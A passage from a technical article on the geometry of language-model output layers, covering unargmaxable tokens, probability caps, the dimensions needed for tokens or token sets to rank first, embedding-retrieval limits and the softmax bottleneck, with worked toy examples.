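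Only the upper surface of the hull, its roof, determines which tokens can win. If D's bias were −0.3, its point would lie below the flat triangle and outside the hull of the other three points, but D would still lose everywhere. In the logit, the height of a token's point is multiplied by the previous section's extra coordinate, which always equals 1. A point below the triangle could win only if this coordinate were negative.

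For the same reason, as Grivas notes, adding biases gives a layer less freedom than adding a dimension. The biases act as weights on an extra coordinate fixed at 1, which limits D's lead to 0.3. If the network could vary that coordinate, it could raise D's lead without limit by making the coordinate larger.

Demeter and colleagues left biases out of their proof but argued that a bias can change the effect only by a constant factor, and that the probabilities of tokens inside the hull remain bounded. The first point is correct if it refers to odds, since a bias of 0.3 multiplies D's odds against the rest of the vocabulary by about 1.35 at every hidden state. But their theorem bounds the probability of a token inside the hull by that of another token, and a bias can break this bound. With the same bias of 0.3, D has a probability of 0.31 at the origin, while the others have 0.23 each.

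Leaving out the biases probably made little difference to their experiments. In one of their trained models, the biases averaged −0.13 for tokens that they classified as inside the hull and 0.02 for the rest, so on average the biases slightly lowered the inner tokens' logits relative to the others. Grivas and colleagues nevertheless included biases when they searched larger models.

### How much probability a token loses

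Demeter and colleagues give the example of a model completing "the United States of". They write that the model could not give "America" a high probability if the word's vector were inside the hull. Their theorem implies that the probability can't exceed one half, since some other token is always at least as probable. The theorem doesn't give the exact limit, but we can derive one from the weights.

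The derivation uses the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. For positive numbers x_j and weights that sum to one, the weighted average Σ_j λ_jx_j is at least as large as the product of the x_j, each raised to the power λ_j. Setting x_j = exp(z_j)/λ_j, and leaving out tokens with zero weight, gives

Σ_j exp(z_j) ≥ exp(Σ_j λ_jz_j + H(λ))

Here H(λ) = −Σ_j λ_j ln λ_j is the entropy of the weights. It is zero when one token has all the weight, and it grows as the weight spreads more evenly over more tokens. If the weights produce W_i, then Σ_j λ_jz_j equals z_i + δ, where δ = Σ_j λ_jb_j − b_i. The exponentials of the other tokens therefore add up to at least exp(H(λ) + δ) times token i's own, and so

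p_i ≤ 1/(1 + exp(H(λ) + δ))

Every set of weights that produces W_i gives a valid cap. The lowest of these caps is exact, meaning some hidden states reach it or come arbitrarily close to it. The proof exchanges a maximum and a minimum as before, with the entropy added.

D's weights of ½, ¼ and ¼ have an entropy of about 1.04, so without biases D's probability can't exceed 0.261. D reaches this cap when the other tokens' probabilities are proportional to their weights. This happens near (0.231, 0), where A has a probability of 0.37 and B and C have 0.18 each.

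The next table gives the cap for several possible positions of a fourth token alongside A, B and C, again without biases.

| Vector of the fourth token | Weights on A, B and C | Entropy | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), a duplicate of A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1.94, 0), close to A | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| (0.5, 1), midpoint of A and B | ½, ½, 0 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| (0.5, 0), D's vector | ½, ¼, ¼ | 1.04 | 0.26 |
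| (0, 0), the centre of the triangle | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.10 | 0.25 |

The highest probability a token inside the hull can reach therefore depends on how deep it lies. A token close to a corner can still get almost half of the probability, but a token whose vector is the average of all the others can never get more than 1/V, the share it would have if all tokens were equally likely. In a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, that is about four in a million. If "America" were inside the hull, its probability could not exceed one half, and the weights would determine whether it could be high enough to matter.

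The cap for the midpoint of A and B agrees with the appendix of Demeter and colleagues, who show that a token on a face of the hull has a probability of at most 1/n when n tokens, including itself, are tied. At a hidden state on the border, n is three. The entropy formula extends the cap of one third to all other hidden states.

A bias raises the cap without removing it. With a bias of 0.3, D's cap rises from 0.261 to 0.323. D still reaches its cap at the same hidden state, near (0.231, 0), which lies just outside D's region and where token A is the most likely, with a probability of about 0.34. D would need a bias of about 3.2 for its probability to reach 0.9. By contrast, if a token at a corner of the hull has no duplicate, its probability approaches one as the hidden state moves further out within its region.

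In a layer without biases, changing the temperature can't raise an inner token's probability above the cap. It only rescales the hidden state, and the cap holds for every hidden state.

### What "never" means

Greedy decoding cannot produce an unargmaxable token, except in the ties described above, but sampling can, as Pappalardo and 苏剑林 point out. Near (0.231, 0), plain sampling would return D about one time in four.

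Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and samples from those, so it can still produce an unargmaxable token that ranks among them. In the toy model without biases, D's logit is an average of the other three. Apart from ties, D therefore always ranks second or third, and top-k sampling with k = 3 always keeps it.

Grivas and colleagues counted the token rankings that such layers can produce. With four tokens and two dimensions, at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur without biases, and at most 18 with them. In the toy model, the 12 are the rankings in which D comes second or third. Giving D a bias of 0.3 adds the six in which it comes first.

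Top-k sampling can raise a token's probability above its cap, because it rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps so that they sum to one. With k = 2 near (0.231, 0), only A and D remain, and D's probability rises from 0.26 to 0.41.

Beam search, a common method in machine translation, keeps several partial texts at each step and ranks them by the product of their tokens' probabilities. Suppose it keeps two texts and the first hidden state is (0.231, 0). The texts then begin with A (probability 0.37) and D (0.26). If the best next token has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after D, the two texts' products are about 0.15 and 0.24. The text that begins with D now ranks first, although D was not the most probable first token.

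Unargmaxable tokens can therefore appear in the output of beam search. Grivas and colleagues noted in 2022 that translation systems usually use beam search rather than greedy decoding, but they left for future work the question of how much these tokens affect beam search in practice. Grivas's thesis still listed the question as open two years later.

Whether a token is unargmaxable also depends on which other tokens are available. Some programs forbid certain tokens at certain steps, for instance to enforce an output format. If a program forbids A, D becomes a corner of the triangle formed by B, C and D, so greedy decoding can choose it. At (1, 0), D scores 0.5, while B and C each score −1.

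Even under greedy decoding, a model that can never predict a particular token can often write the same string with other, usually shorter, tokens. Grivas points out that it can also rephrase the sentence, but that these alternatives may not work as easily for names and identifiers.

A token with a nonempty region may still never come first, because the network may never produce a hidden state inside that region. Pappalardo therefore treats the number of unargmaxable tokens as a lower bound on the number that greedy decoding can never produce.

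## How many dimensions it takes for every token, or set of tokens, to come out on top

D can never win in the toy model because of where its vector lies, not because the model has only two dimensions. As the previous section showed, D would have a region if its vector were at (−2, 0). Two dimensions are enough for every token to win somewhere, however large the vocabulary is. Letting every set of k tokens share first place takes 2k dimensions, and producing every possible ranking takes almost as many dimensions as there are tokens.

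### Tokens on a circle

Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough for every token to come out on top, by placing the unembedding vectors at different points on a circle of radius one. Because the vectors are equally long, every token is a corner of the convex hull, and a hidden state that points along a token's vector makes that token the most likely. As this hidden state grows from zero, the token's probability rises continuously from 1/V towards one, which covers every probability a most likely token can have. Basri and Jacobs have since extended the result to the probabilities of several top tokens at once.

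One dimension is too few without biases, because only the tokens with the largest and smallest weights can win. Suitable biases let every token win. For example, if token i has W_i = i and b_i = −i²/2, the regions form an ordinary Voronoi diagram, so the token whose weight is nearest to h wins.

The circle is a very inefficient arrangement, however. Suppose V tokens sit at equal distances around it, and a hidden state of length r points at one of them. That token's logit is r, and its two neighbours' logits are r·cos(2π/V), so the gap is

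r(1 − cos(2π/V)) ≈ 2π²r/V²

For the token to have a probability of 99 per cent, its logit must exceed those of its neighbours by about 5.3. With 100,000 tokens, this requires a hidden state with a length of about 2.7 billion, and doubling the vocabulary would quadruple that length. Longer unembedding vectors would allow a shorter hidden state, but the product of the two lengths would still have to be 2.7 billion. The largest logits would be about that size, where standard 32-bit floating-point numbers are 256 apart, so a computer would usually round the logits of the winner and its neighbours to the same value. The direction of the hidden state would also have to be very precise, since each token's wedge is only 0.0036 degrees wide.

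Extra dimensions quickly reduce this cost because they leave more room between the vectors. The table gives estimates for 100,000 vectors of length one.

| Arrangement | d | Length of hidden state for 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced on a circle | 2 | 2.7 billion |
| Evenly spread over a sphere | 3 | about 90,000 |
| Random directions | 2,560 | 16.2 |
| All at right angles to each other | 100,000 | 16.1 |

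With 2,560 dimensions, random directions are almost as good as a separate dimension for each token.

### Why random vectors are nearly always corners

Suppose we draw every coordinate of every unembedding vector independently from a standard normal distribution, then use each token's own vector as the hidden state. The token's logit is then its vector's squared length, which is close to the number of dimensions, d. Any other token's logit is the dot product of two unrelated vectors, whose positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so its typical size is √d. With 2,560 dimensions, the token scores about 2,560, while a typical rival scores within about 50 of zero and the best of 262,143 rivals scores only about 230. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) describes the same effect geometrically: random points become nearly orthogonal as the number of dimensions increases.

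A short calculation turns this into a guarantee. The chance that one given rival scores at least as high as a token at that token's own vector is at most half of 2^(−d/2). There are fewer than V² ways to choose a token and a rival, so the chance that any token fails the test is less than

V² / 2^(1 + d/2)

For 262,144 tokens in 100 dimensions, this is about one in 33,000. In 2,560 dimensions it is 2^(−1245), which is effectively zero. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows only logarithmically with vocabulary size.

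*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) proves a more general theorem about random vectors and sets of tokens. For single tokens, it gives the same logarithmic growth in the number of dimensions. It also guarantees that each token can win by a margin that doesn't shrink as the vocabulary grows, so small errors in the hidden state don't change the winner.

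Grivas and colleagues simulated 10,000 tokens, drawing their vectors and biases uniformly between −1 and 1, and concluded that one should expect no unargmaxable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions. Under the formula above, which assumes normally distributed vectors and no biases, it takes about 60 dimensions to bring the chance of any failure below 5 per cent. The formula is stricter because it counts a token as a failure if it doesn't score highest at its own vector, even though it may score highest elsewhere, as E does.

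These results describe a layer before training. Training can move vectors close together or into the hull, however many dimensions there are.

### Counting rankings

A hidden state determines a ranking of the whole vocabulary as well as the top token. When hidden states are two-dimensional, each pair of tokens ties along a line through the origin, and crossing that line swaps their order in the ranking. Four tokens make six pairs, and six lines cut the plane into 12 wedges, so only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur.

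Thomas Cover's 1967 paper gives a recurrence for any number of dimensions. If Q(n, d) is the number of rankings of n tokens that a layer without biases can produce in d dimensions, then

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n·Q(n, d − 1)

One dimension allows only an order and its reverse, so Q(n, 1) = 2. Two tokens have two rankings in any number of dimensions. The recurrence then gives Q(3, 2) = 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 and Q(4, 2) = 6 + 3 × 2 = 12, which matches the count of wedges.

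The recurrence follows because the count is the same for all vectors in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three vectors on a line. We can therefore give the new token an extremely long vector. The new token then ranks first almost everywhere on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, and last almost everywhere on the other. If the region of an old ranking lies on one side, it yields one new ranking. If the hyperplane cuts through the region, it yields n + 1, because the new token moves past the n old ones one at a time as the hidden state crosses the hyperplane. The hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, so it cuts through Q(n, d − 1) regions.

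The same recurrence works with biases, but it starts from zero dimensions, where the biases alone produce one ranking. For four tokens in two dimensions, it gives the 18 rankings mentioned in the previous section. The next table shows how the counts grow for ten tokens, using figures from Grivas and colleagues.

| d | Rankings without biases | Rankings with biases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 916 |
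| 5 | 128,288 | 342,964 |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 3,265,920 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 (all) | 3,628,800 (all) |

A layer can produce every ranking only if d is at least V − 1, and in real models d is far smaller. With 262,144 tokens and 2,560 dimensions, the number of possible rankings has more than 1.3 million digits, while the number that a layer without biases can produce has fewer than 20,000 digits.

### A plane through the braid arrangement

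Grivas and colleagues explain the missing rankings by looking at the space of logits instead of the space of hidden states. The logits for a vocabulary of V tokens are the coordinates of a point in V dimensions. For each pair of tokens, the points where their logits are equal form a hyperplane. Together these hyperplanes are called the braid arrangement, and they divide the space into one region for every possible ranking of the tokens.

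We can plot the logits of three tokens in three-dimensional space. For each pair of tokens, the points where their logits are equal form a plane. The three planes meet along the line where all three logits are equal, and they divide the space into six wedges, one for each ranking of the tokens. If the hidden state has two coordinates, the layer can reach only a plane of logits through the origin, but this plane normally cuts through all six wedges, so every ranking occurs.

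Four tokens need a four-dimensional space, but we can remove the direction in which all logits rise together because it doesn't affect the ranking. In the remaining three dimensions, six planes through a common centre form 24 regions. The layer's own plane also passes through the centre and can cut through only 12 of them. Biases shift the plane off the centre, so it cuts through six more regions, which appear on it as bounded pieces.

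Tilting the plane changes which regions it passes through, but not how many. In the toy model, the plane misses all six regions where D comes first. If D's vector is at (−2, 0) instead, the plane still passes through 12 regions, but D comes first in two of them.

### Sets of tokens tied for first place

The words "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all plausible after "the cat sat on the". To give these three tokens equal probability and all others almost none, the layer needs a hidden state where the three tie for the highest logit. Scaling up that hidden state then shrinks the other tokens' probabilities towards zero.

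A set of tokens can tie for first place, with all others scoring lower, when they are the corners of one face of the convex hull. "Face" includes single corners and edges as well as flat sides. On a circle, only neighbouring tokens share an edge, so with 100,000 tokens, only 100,000 of the roughly five billion possible pairs can tie at the top.

A k-neighbourly polytope is a convex hull in which every set of up to k corners forms a face. A tetrahedron is 3-neighbourly, since an edge joins every two corners and every three corners form a triangular side. A cube is only 1-neighbourly, because no edge joins opposite corners. In three dimensions, only a tetrahedron has an edge between every pair of corners, but in four dimensions there are polytopes with this property for any number of corners from five up.

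Zucchet and colleagues show that an output layer without biases can let every set of k tokens tie at the top if and only if it has at least 2k dimensions. This holds when the vocabulary has at least 2k + 2 tokens and more tokens than dimensions. It also assumes ideal token vectors and a network that can produce any hidden state.

The construction assigns each token a different number t and places its vector at (t, t², …, t^d) on the moment curve. The token's dot product with a hidden state is then a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the coordinates of the hidden state. For a chosen set of k tokens to tie for the highest logit, this polynomial must have the same value at all the chosen tokens and a lower value at every other token. The product of (t − s)² over the chosen tokens' numbers s is a polynomial of degree 2k that is zero at the chosen tokens and positive elsewhere. We reverse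 its sign and drop the constant term, which shifts all the logits equally.

For example, suppose six tokens are numbered 1 to 6, and tokens 2 and 5 should tie for first. The product (t − 2)²(t − 5)² expands to t⁴ − 14t³ + 69t² − 140t + 100, so the hidden state is (140, −69, 14, −1).

| t | Unembedding vector | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 84 |
| 2 | (2, 4, 8, 16) | 100 |
| 3 | (3, 9, 27, 81) | 96 |
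| 4 | (4, 16, 64, 256) | 96 |
| 5 | (5, 25, 125, 625) | 100 |
| 6 | (6, 36, 216, 1296) | 84 |

Tokens 2 and 5 each have a probability of 0.49. The same four dimensions would work for any other pair and for any number of tokens.

Fewer than 2k dimensions are not enough. By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. At a shared point, a weighted average of one group's vectors equals a weighted average of the other's, so the same weighted averages of their logits are also equal. Neither group can then have all its logits above all of the other's. The same argument rules out D, with a single token in place of one group. When d is less than 2k, the smaller group has at most k tokens and can never take the top places on its own.

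### Allowing for errors

Gemma 4 E4B has 2,560 dimensions, so with ideal vectors any 1,280 of its tokens could tie for the highest score. No trained model is likely to come close, because the moment curve requires almost perfect precision. If 262,144 tokens were numbered 1 to 262,144, some fourth coordinates would be about 5 × 10²¹, and a tiny relative error in the hidden state would change which tokens score highest.

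The size of the problem depends on the margin. When all vectors have length one, the margin is the distance between the chosen tokens' scores and a threshold that separates them from the rest. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related construction for sets of k items, which fixes the threshold at zero and takes 2k + 1 dimensions. For pairs drawn from 262,144 items, the guaranteed margin is only about 10⁻²³. With unlimited dimensions, the best margin for sets of k is about 1/(2√k), or 0.35 for pairs.

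Zucchet and colleagues show that random vectors avoid this fragility. If d is at least a constant times k·log(V/k), random vectors very probably give every set of k tokens a margin of order 1/√k. The output then stays close to the desired probabilities even if a small enough error moves the hidden state in the worst possible direction. The tolerable error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, so larger sets require more precise hidden states. Bangachev and colleagues prove that any vectors with margins of order 1/√k for every set need at least a constant times k·log(V/k) dimensions, so no arrangement can do much better than random vectors. For ten tokens out of 262,144, k·log(V/k) is about 100, compared with 20 dimensions for exact ties, but the theorems don't specify the constant.

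Zucchet and colleagues also tested whether more dimensions help real networks with ambiguous predictions. They trained small transformers on text generated from the three-word statistics of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, so they knew the correct probabilities for every next word. Larger hidden states improved predictions where many words could follow but made almost no difference where only one could, while longer training helped about equally in both cases. This fits the theory well. Their evidence from larger models is less specific. The predictions of OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B differed more in ambiguous contexts, but the two models differ in much more than the size of their hidden states.

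### The same question in search engines

Embedding-based search has the same geometry. One network turns each document into a vector, another turns the query into a vector, and the system returns the k documents with the largest dot products. The documents correspond to tokens and the query to a hidden state. The k documents must all score higher than the rest, but they don't have to tie with each other.

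Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a system needs to be able to return every set of k documents. They require each document in the set to outscore every other document by at least 2γ, with all vectors of length one. Two queries that return different sets must then be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap. All these balls fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which limits their number. For n documents, this gives

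d ≥ log(number of sets of k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs and 52 for sets of ten. The best possible margin for sets of k documents is about 1/(2√k), which falls below 0.1 once k exceeds about 25, so no number of dimensions is enough for larger sets. The figures Weller and colleagues list for sets of 100 (425 dimensions) and sets of 1,000 (3,296 dimensions) are therefore too optimistic.

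They then optimised the document and query vectors directly, without any network or text, and increased the number of documents until some pair could no longer be returned. For 100 documents, they needed more than 18 dimensions. They extrapolated from a fitted curve and estimated that 4,096 dimensions would be enough to return any pair from about 250 million documents. They treat this as the best case for any embedding model.

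But four dimensions are enough for every pair from any number of documents. A version of the moment curve made of sines and cosines also keeps all the document vectors at length one. In two dimensions, this curve is the circle. The experiment therefore measured what the optimiser could find rather than what the number of dimensions allows. Bangachev and colleagues found that the training objective matters too. Training with a sigmoid loss, which scores each query and document pair separately, succeeded in far fewer dimensions than training with the loss Weller and colleagues used.

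Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT from simple questions, such as who likes apples, and found that leading embedding models did badly on it. Too few dimensions may not be the main cause of such failures. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that on realistic benchmarks, search models often perform far below what their document vectors would allow, because the network doesn't produce the better query vectors that exist.

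### Several labels at once

Some classifiers choose a set of labels instead of one winner, for example all the topics of an article. They score each label separately and output every label whose score is positive. Grivas compares this to slicing a pizza, where each label is a topping that covers one half. With three toppings, the three cuts through the centre make at most six slices. Three toppings have eight possible combinations, so at least two don't appear on any slice, and one of these may be the combination with no toppings.

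Producing every combination of n labels takes n dimensions, but most practical tasks need only small sets. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* (2023), Grivas, Vergari and Lopez use the sine and cosine version of the moment curve to design an output layer that can produce every set of up to k labels. They add a coordinate fixed at 1 to each label's vector so that the hidden state can set the threshold, which brings the total to 2k + 1 dimensions. The construction that Bangachev and colleagues analyse uses the same number.

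### Dimension and arrangement

If the vectors are in general position, the number of dimensions fixes how many rankings a layer can produce. It also determines whether any arrangement of the vectors could let every set of k tokens take the top k places. Two or more dimensions are enough for every token to have a non-empty region, but whether a particular token does depends on how the vectors are arranged and on any biases.

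An arrangement of vectors that is better for single tokens can be worse for sets of tokens. The table compares the toy model with the version that has D's vector at (−2, 0).

| D's vector | Rankings | Tokens that can win | Pairs that can take the top two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| (−2, 0) | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Moving D gives it a region, but A and D can no longer be the top two tokens, and neither can B and C. The line from A to D now crosses the line from B to C at (−1, 0), so a weighted average of A's and D's logits always equals the average of B's and C's.

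## The softmax bottleneck: probability distributions the output layer cannot express

A model can rank its tokens correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. Take a layer with one dimension, no biases and three tokens, whose unembedding vectors are −1, 0 and 1. The hidden state is a single number h, and the logits are −h, 0 and h. The first and third logits always add up to twice the second, so the probabilities satisfy

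p₁·p₃ = p₂²

Suppose that in some context the first and third tokens should each have probability 0.45, and the second 0.10. Then p₁p₃ would be 0.2025 and p₂² would be 0.01. The two must be equal, so no hidden state produces this distribution. Whenever p₁ equals p₃, p₂ must equal them too, and each token gets one third.

Every possible distribution over three tokens can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Because h is a single number, the layer's outputs form a single curve through that triangle. A bias of about −1.5 on the second token would move the curve so that it passes through (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), but it would then miss (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Other vectors would give other curves, but after training the vectors and biases are the same for every text, so the outputs for all contexts must lie on the same curve.

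### The rank argument

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved the general version and named the limit in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. Their argument starts from a table with one row for each context and one column for each token. Each entry is the natural logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. The table's rank is the smallest number of fixed rows needed to build every row in the table by adding multiples of them.

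The model's own table has a low rank. Each row of logits is a weighted sum of d fixed rows, where the weights are the coordinates of the hidden state and the i-th fixed row contains the i-th coordinate of all V unembedding vectors. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which adds at most one more fixed row, a row of ones. The model's table therefore has rank at most d + 1, or d + 2 if the output layer has biases.

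If the true table has a higher rank than this limit, the two tables can't be equal, so the model gives a wrong probability in at least one context. A larger or better-trained network can't prevent this error if d stays the same.

Three contexts are enough to show this for a layer with one dimension.

| Context | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
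| Third | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The logarithms of these probabilities form a table of rank three, but the layer's table has rank at most two, so no three vectors can match the probabilities in all three contexts. In two dimensions, any three vectors that form a triangle can produce these distributions and every other distribution over three tokens that has no zeros.

The argument assumes that each context has a definite true distribution. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, note that it is unclear what this means for natural language, and use the distribution behind internet text as a substitute. Yang and colleagues also assume that no true probability is exactly zero, since the logarithm of zero is infinite. They consider a finite list of contexts, but the result also holds for longer lists, because any mismatch in the short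 list remains in the longer one. The remaining premise is that the true table has a rank above d + 1, which they present as a hypothesis about language.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the theorem doesn't give the size of the errors. Changing entries in the ninth decimal place can raise a table's rank from two to the maximum. Finlayson and colleagues therefore use a standard theorem about singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern contributes to a table. The smallest possible total squared error in the log-probabilities is the sum of the squares of all but the d + 1 largest singular values.

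This measure weights every token equally. Estimating a probability of 0.5 as 0.005 counts as much as estimating one in ten million as one in a billion, because both are wrong by a factor of 100, even though a reader of the model's output would notice only the first error.

### Identities among probabilities

The rule p₁·p₃ = p₂² is one of many identities that an output layer can impose. To find them, we look for numbers a_i, one per token, that sum to zero and also satisfy Σ_i a_iW_i = 0. Writing Z for the denominator of softmax, we get

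Σ_i a_i ln p_i = Σ_i a_i(W_i·h + b_i − ln Z) = Σ_i a_ib_i

The hidden state drops out because the weighted vectors sum to zero, and Z drops out because the a_i sum to zero. The right side depends only on the biases, so it is the same in every context. If the layer has no biases, the right side is zero.

In the toy model, D = A/2 + B/4 + C/4, so we can set a to 1 for D, −½ for A and −¼ each for B and C. The identity is then

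p_D = p_A^(1/2)·p_B^(1/4)·p_C^(1/4)

At the hidden state (1, 1), A, B and C have probabilities of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.004, and the formula gives D a probability of 0.14.

The layer can produce any distribution that has no zeros and satisfies all of these identities because, by linear algebra, there are then a hidden state h and a constant c such that ln p_i = W_i·h + b_i + c for every token. There are V − d − 1 independent identities, or more if all the vectors lie in one hyperplane. The toy model has one, and K2-Horizon 3.7B, with 250,624 tokens and 2,560 dimensions, has at least 248,063.

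If the output layer has no biases, the identities hold at every sampling temperature, because changing the temperature multiplies both sides of their logarithmic form by the same factor. They don't hold for Gemma 4's final probabilities, because that model applies a nonlinear function to each logit before softmax.

Moving an identity's negative terms to the other side puts opposing tokens on opposite sides of the equation. The table shows the result for the toy model and for the version with D at (−2, 0).

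| D's vector | Identity | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | p_D = p_A^(1/2)·p_B^(1/4)·p_C^(1/4) | D can't come first |
| (−2, 0) | p_A·p_D³ = p_B²·p_C² | A and D can't take the top two places, and neither can B and C |

The right side of the first identity is a weighted geometric mean, so it can't exceed the largest probability in it. Without biases, a token is unargmaxable exactly when its probability is always a weighted geometric mean of other tokens' probabilities, with fixed weights. This is the convex-hull theorem restated in probabilities, with the hull's weights as exponents.

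With biases, the geometric mean is multiplied by the constant exp(b_i − Σ_j λ_jb_j). The token is unargmaxable if this constant is 1 or less in at least one such identity.

Every layer with more than d + 1 tokens has a bottleneck, but it has unargmaxable tokens only if some identity has a single token on one side. If every identity has several tokens on each side, any token can be the most probable, but some combinations of tokens can never be the highest-ranked together.

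### Distributions with several peaks

An identity with two tokens on each side can prevent a model from expressing the right next-word distribution in ordinary sentences. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, give the example of a jester who debates whether to bow first to the woman or the king, and then decides on one of them. Both "woman" and "king" should be likely next words, and "queen" and "man" should be unlikely.

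In many models, the vectors of these four words roughly form a parallelogram, with king + woman = queen + man. Chang and McCallum trace this to the training text. Contexts that favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree. If the parallelogram were exact, the layer would impose

p_king·p_woman = p_queen·p_man

If "king" and "woman" each had a probability of 0.45, the probabilities of "queen" and "man" would need a product of 0.2025, but they can sum to at most 0.10. Two probabilities with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal. So when "king" and "woman" are equally likely, "queen" and "man" together must be at least as probable as "king" and "woman" together, and neither "king" nor "woman" can exceed 0.25. "King" and "queen" can both be likely while "man" and "woman" are both very unlikely, because "king" and "queen" lie on the same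 edge of the parallelogram. In that case, the ratio of "king" to "queen" only has to match the ratio of "man" to "woman".

The distribution in the jester's sentence has two peaks because two likely words have vectors far apart, with unlikely words between them. Similarly, the one-dimensional layer cannot produce (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), because the unlikely second token lies halfway between the other two. Increasing d alone doesn't help. Any four vectors in the same plane satisfy an identity that constrains their words' probabilities, and the constraint remains unless training moves the vectors out of that plane.

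Chang and McCallum state their general theorem for words whose vectors are linearly dependent, and it covers only positive logits. This restriction matters because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, in a one-dimensional layer with token vectors 1 and 2, the first token can't have a positive logit higher than the second's. But at h = −1 the logits are −1 and −2, so the first token is more probable. Only linear dependences whose coefficients sum to zero, like the parallelogram, restrict the probabilities themselves.

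In practice, word embeddings form only approximate parallelograms. If king + woman differs from queen + man by a small vector ε, the two products differ by a factor of exp(h·ε). In an example from Chang and McCallum, ε has length at most 0.01 and h has length at most 20, so this factor is at most about 1.22.

They tested the effect on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, using sentences that offered a choice between two words from an analogy. They kept the unembedding vectors fixed, trained the model to predict the last word, and tested it on new word pairs. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct token, where lower is better. For comparison, they used a layer that averages the outputs of three softmaxes and so is not constrained by the identities.

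| Word pairs | One softmax | Three softmaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, all relations (validation set) | 2.30 | 1.75 |
| Edge, all relations (validation set) | 2.11 | 1.87 |
| Diagonal, family words (test set) | 2.95 | 2.82 |
| Edge, family words (test set) | 2.38 | 2.27 |

Averaging softmaxes helped more than twice as much on diagonal pairs as on edge pairs, as expected from the geometry. But for family words such as "king" and "woman", the gains on diagonal and edge pairs were almost the same.

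One of Chang and McCallum's examples suggests that the exact identity doesn't always explain the failure. After a sentence about loving either Paris or Germany more, the model with one softmax gave Paris a probability of 0.893, France 0.045 and Germany 0.033. Berlin, the fourth corner of the parallelogram, could have at most the remaining 0.029. The product for Paris and Germany is therefore more than 20 times the product for France and Berlin, whereas an exact parallelogram would make them equal. The word vectors were far enough from a parallelogram to allow Germany a higher probability than the identity would. Chang and McCallum acknowledge that even if a suitable hidden state exists, the network may fail to learn it, or that state may spoil the probabilities of other words.

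Such choices are also rare enough to have little effect on average performance. On ordinary web text, the three softmaxes reduced GPT-2 Small's perplexity only from 18.72 to 18.63.

### What training settles for

When the true distribution is out of reach, training pushes the layer towards the closest one it can produce. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. Finlayson and colleagues use the fact that, at the best hidden state for a context, the model's probabilities p̂ and the true probabilities p* satisfy

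Σ_i p̂_iW_i = Σ_i p*_iW_i

The output layer therefore reproduces the average unembedding vector of the next token. Two contexts with the same average have the same best hidden state, however different their true distributions are.

In the one-dimensional layer, the average is zero for (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5). For all three, the best available output gives each token a probability of one third.

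The same happens to D in the toy model. Suppose D always follows one text, while A follows another text half of the time and B and C each follow it a quarter of the time. Both distributions have the average vector (0.5, 0), so training pushes the hidden state to about (0.231, 0) for both texts. There the model gives D a probability of 0.26, the highest it can reach, but the correct probability is 1 after the first text and 0 after the second.

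### Does language have high rank?

Yang and colleagues gave several reasons to think that the true table has a high rank. Next-word probabilities depend on subtle features of the context. For example, "Korea" often follows "North" in an article on international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. If the rank were only a few hundred, every context would be a combination of a few hundred basic patterns, and they knew of nothing in linguistics or cognitive science corresponding to such a set.

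They also measured the ranks of models trained on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, with a vocabulary of 10,000. An ordinary model with 400 dimensions produced a table of rank 400. A mixture of 15 softmaxes produced one of rank 9,981 and predicted the text better. When they trained models to predict single characters, where the vocabulary is too small for a bottleneck, the mixture didn't improve predictions. These results fit the hypothesis, but the measured ranks are those of models, and a mixture can differ from a single softmax in other ways. Chang and McCallum cite later work that found the bottleneck theory didn't fully explain why mixtures help.

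Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, tried to estimate the rank from text. They counted which tokens followed each sequence of four tokens in several text collections and turned the counts into a table of probabilities. One or two thousand dimensions were enough to halve the approximation error, but it became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000, far more than most models have.

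However, this table contains probabilities, while the theorem concerns their logarithms, and the two can have very different ranks. Imagine 100,000 contexts, each followed with certainty by a different token. Each row of the probability table has a single 1, in a different column from the others, so the table's rank is 100,000 and no small number of patterns approximates it well. Yet a two-dimensional output layer can approximate it as closely as we like by placing the tokens on a circle. So we can't use the rank of the probabilities to work out how many dimensions an output layer needs.

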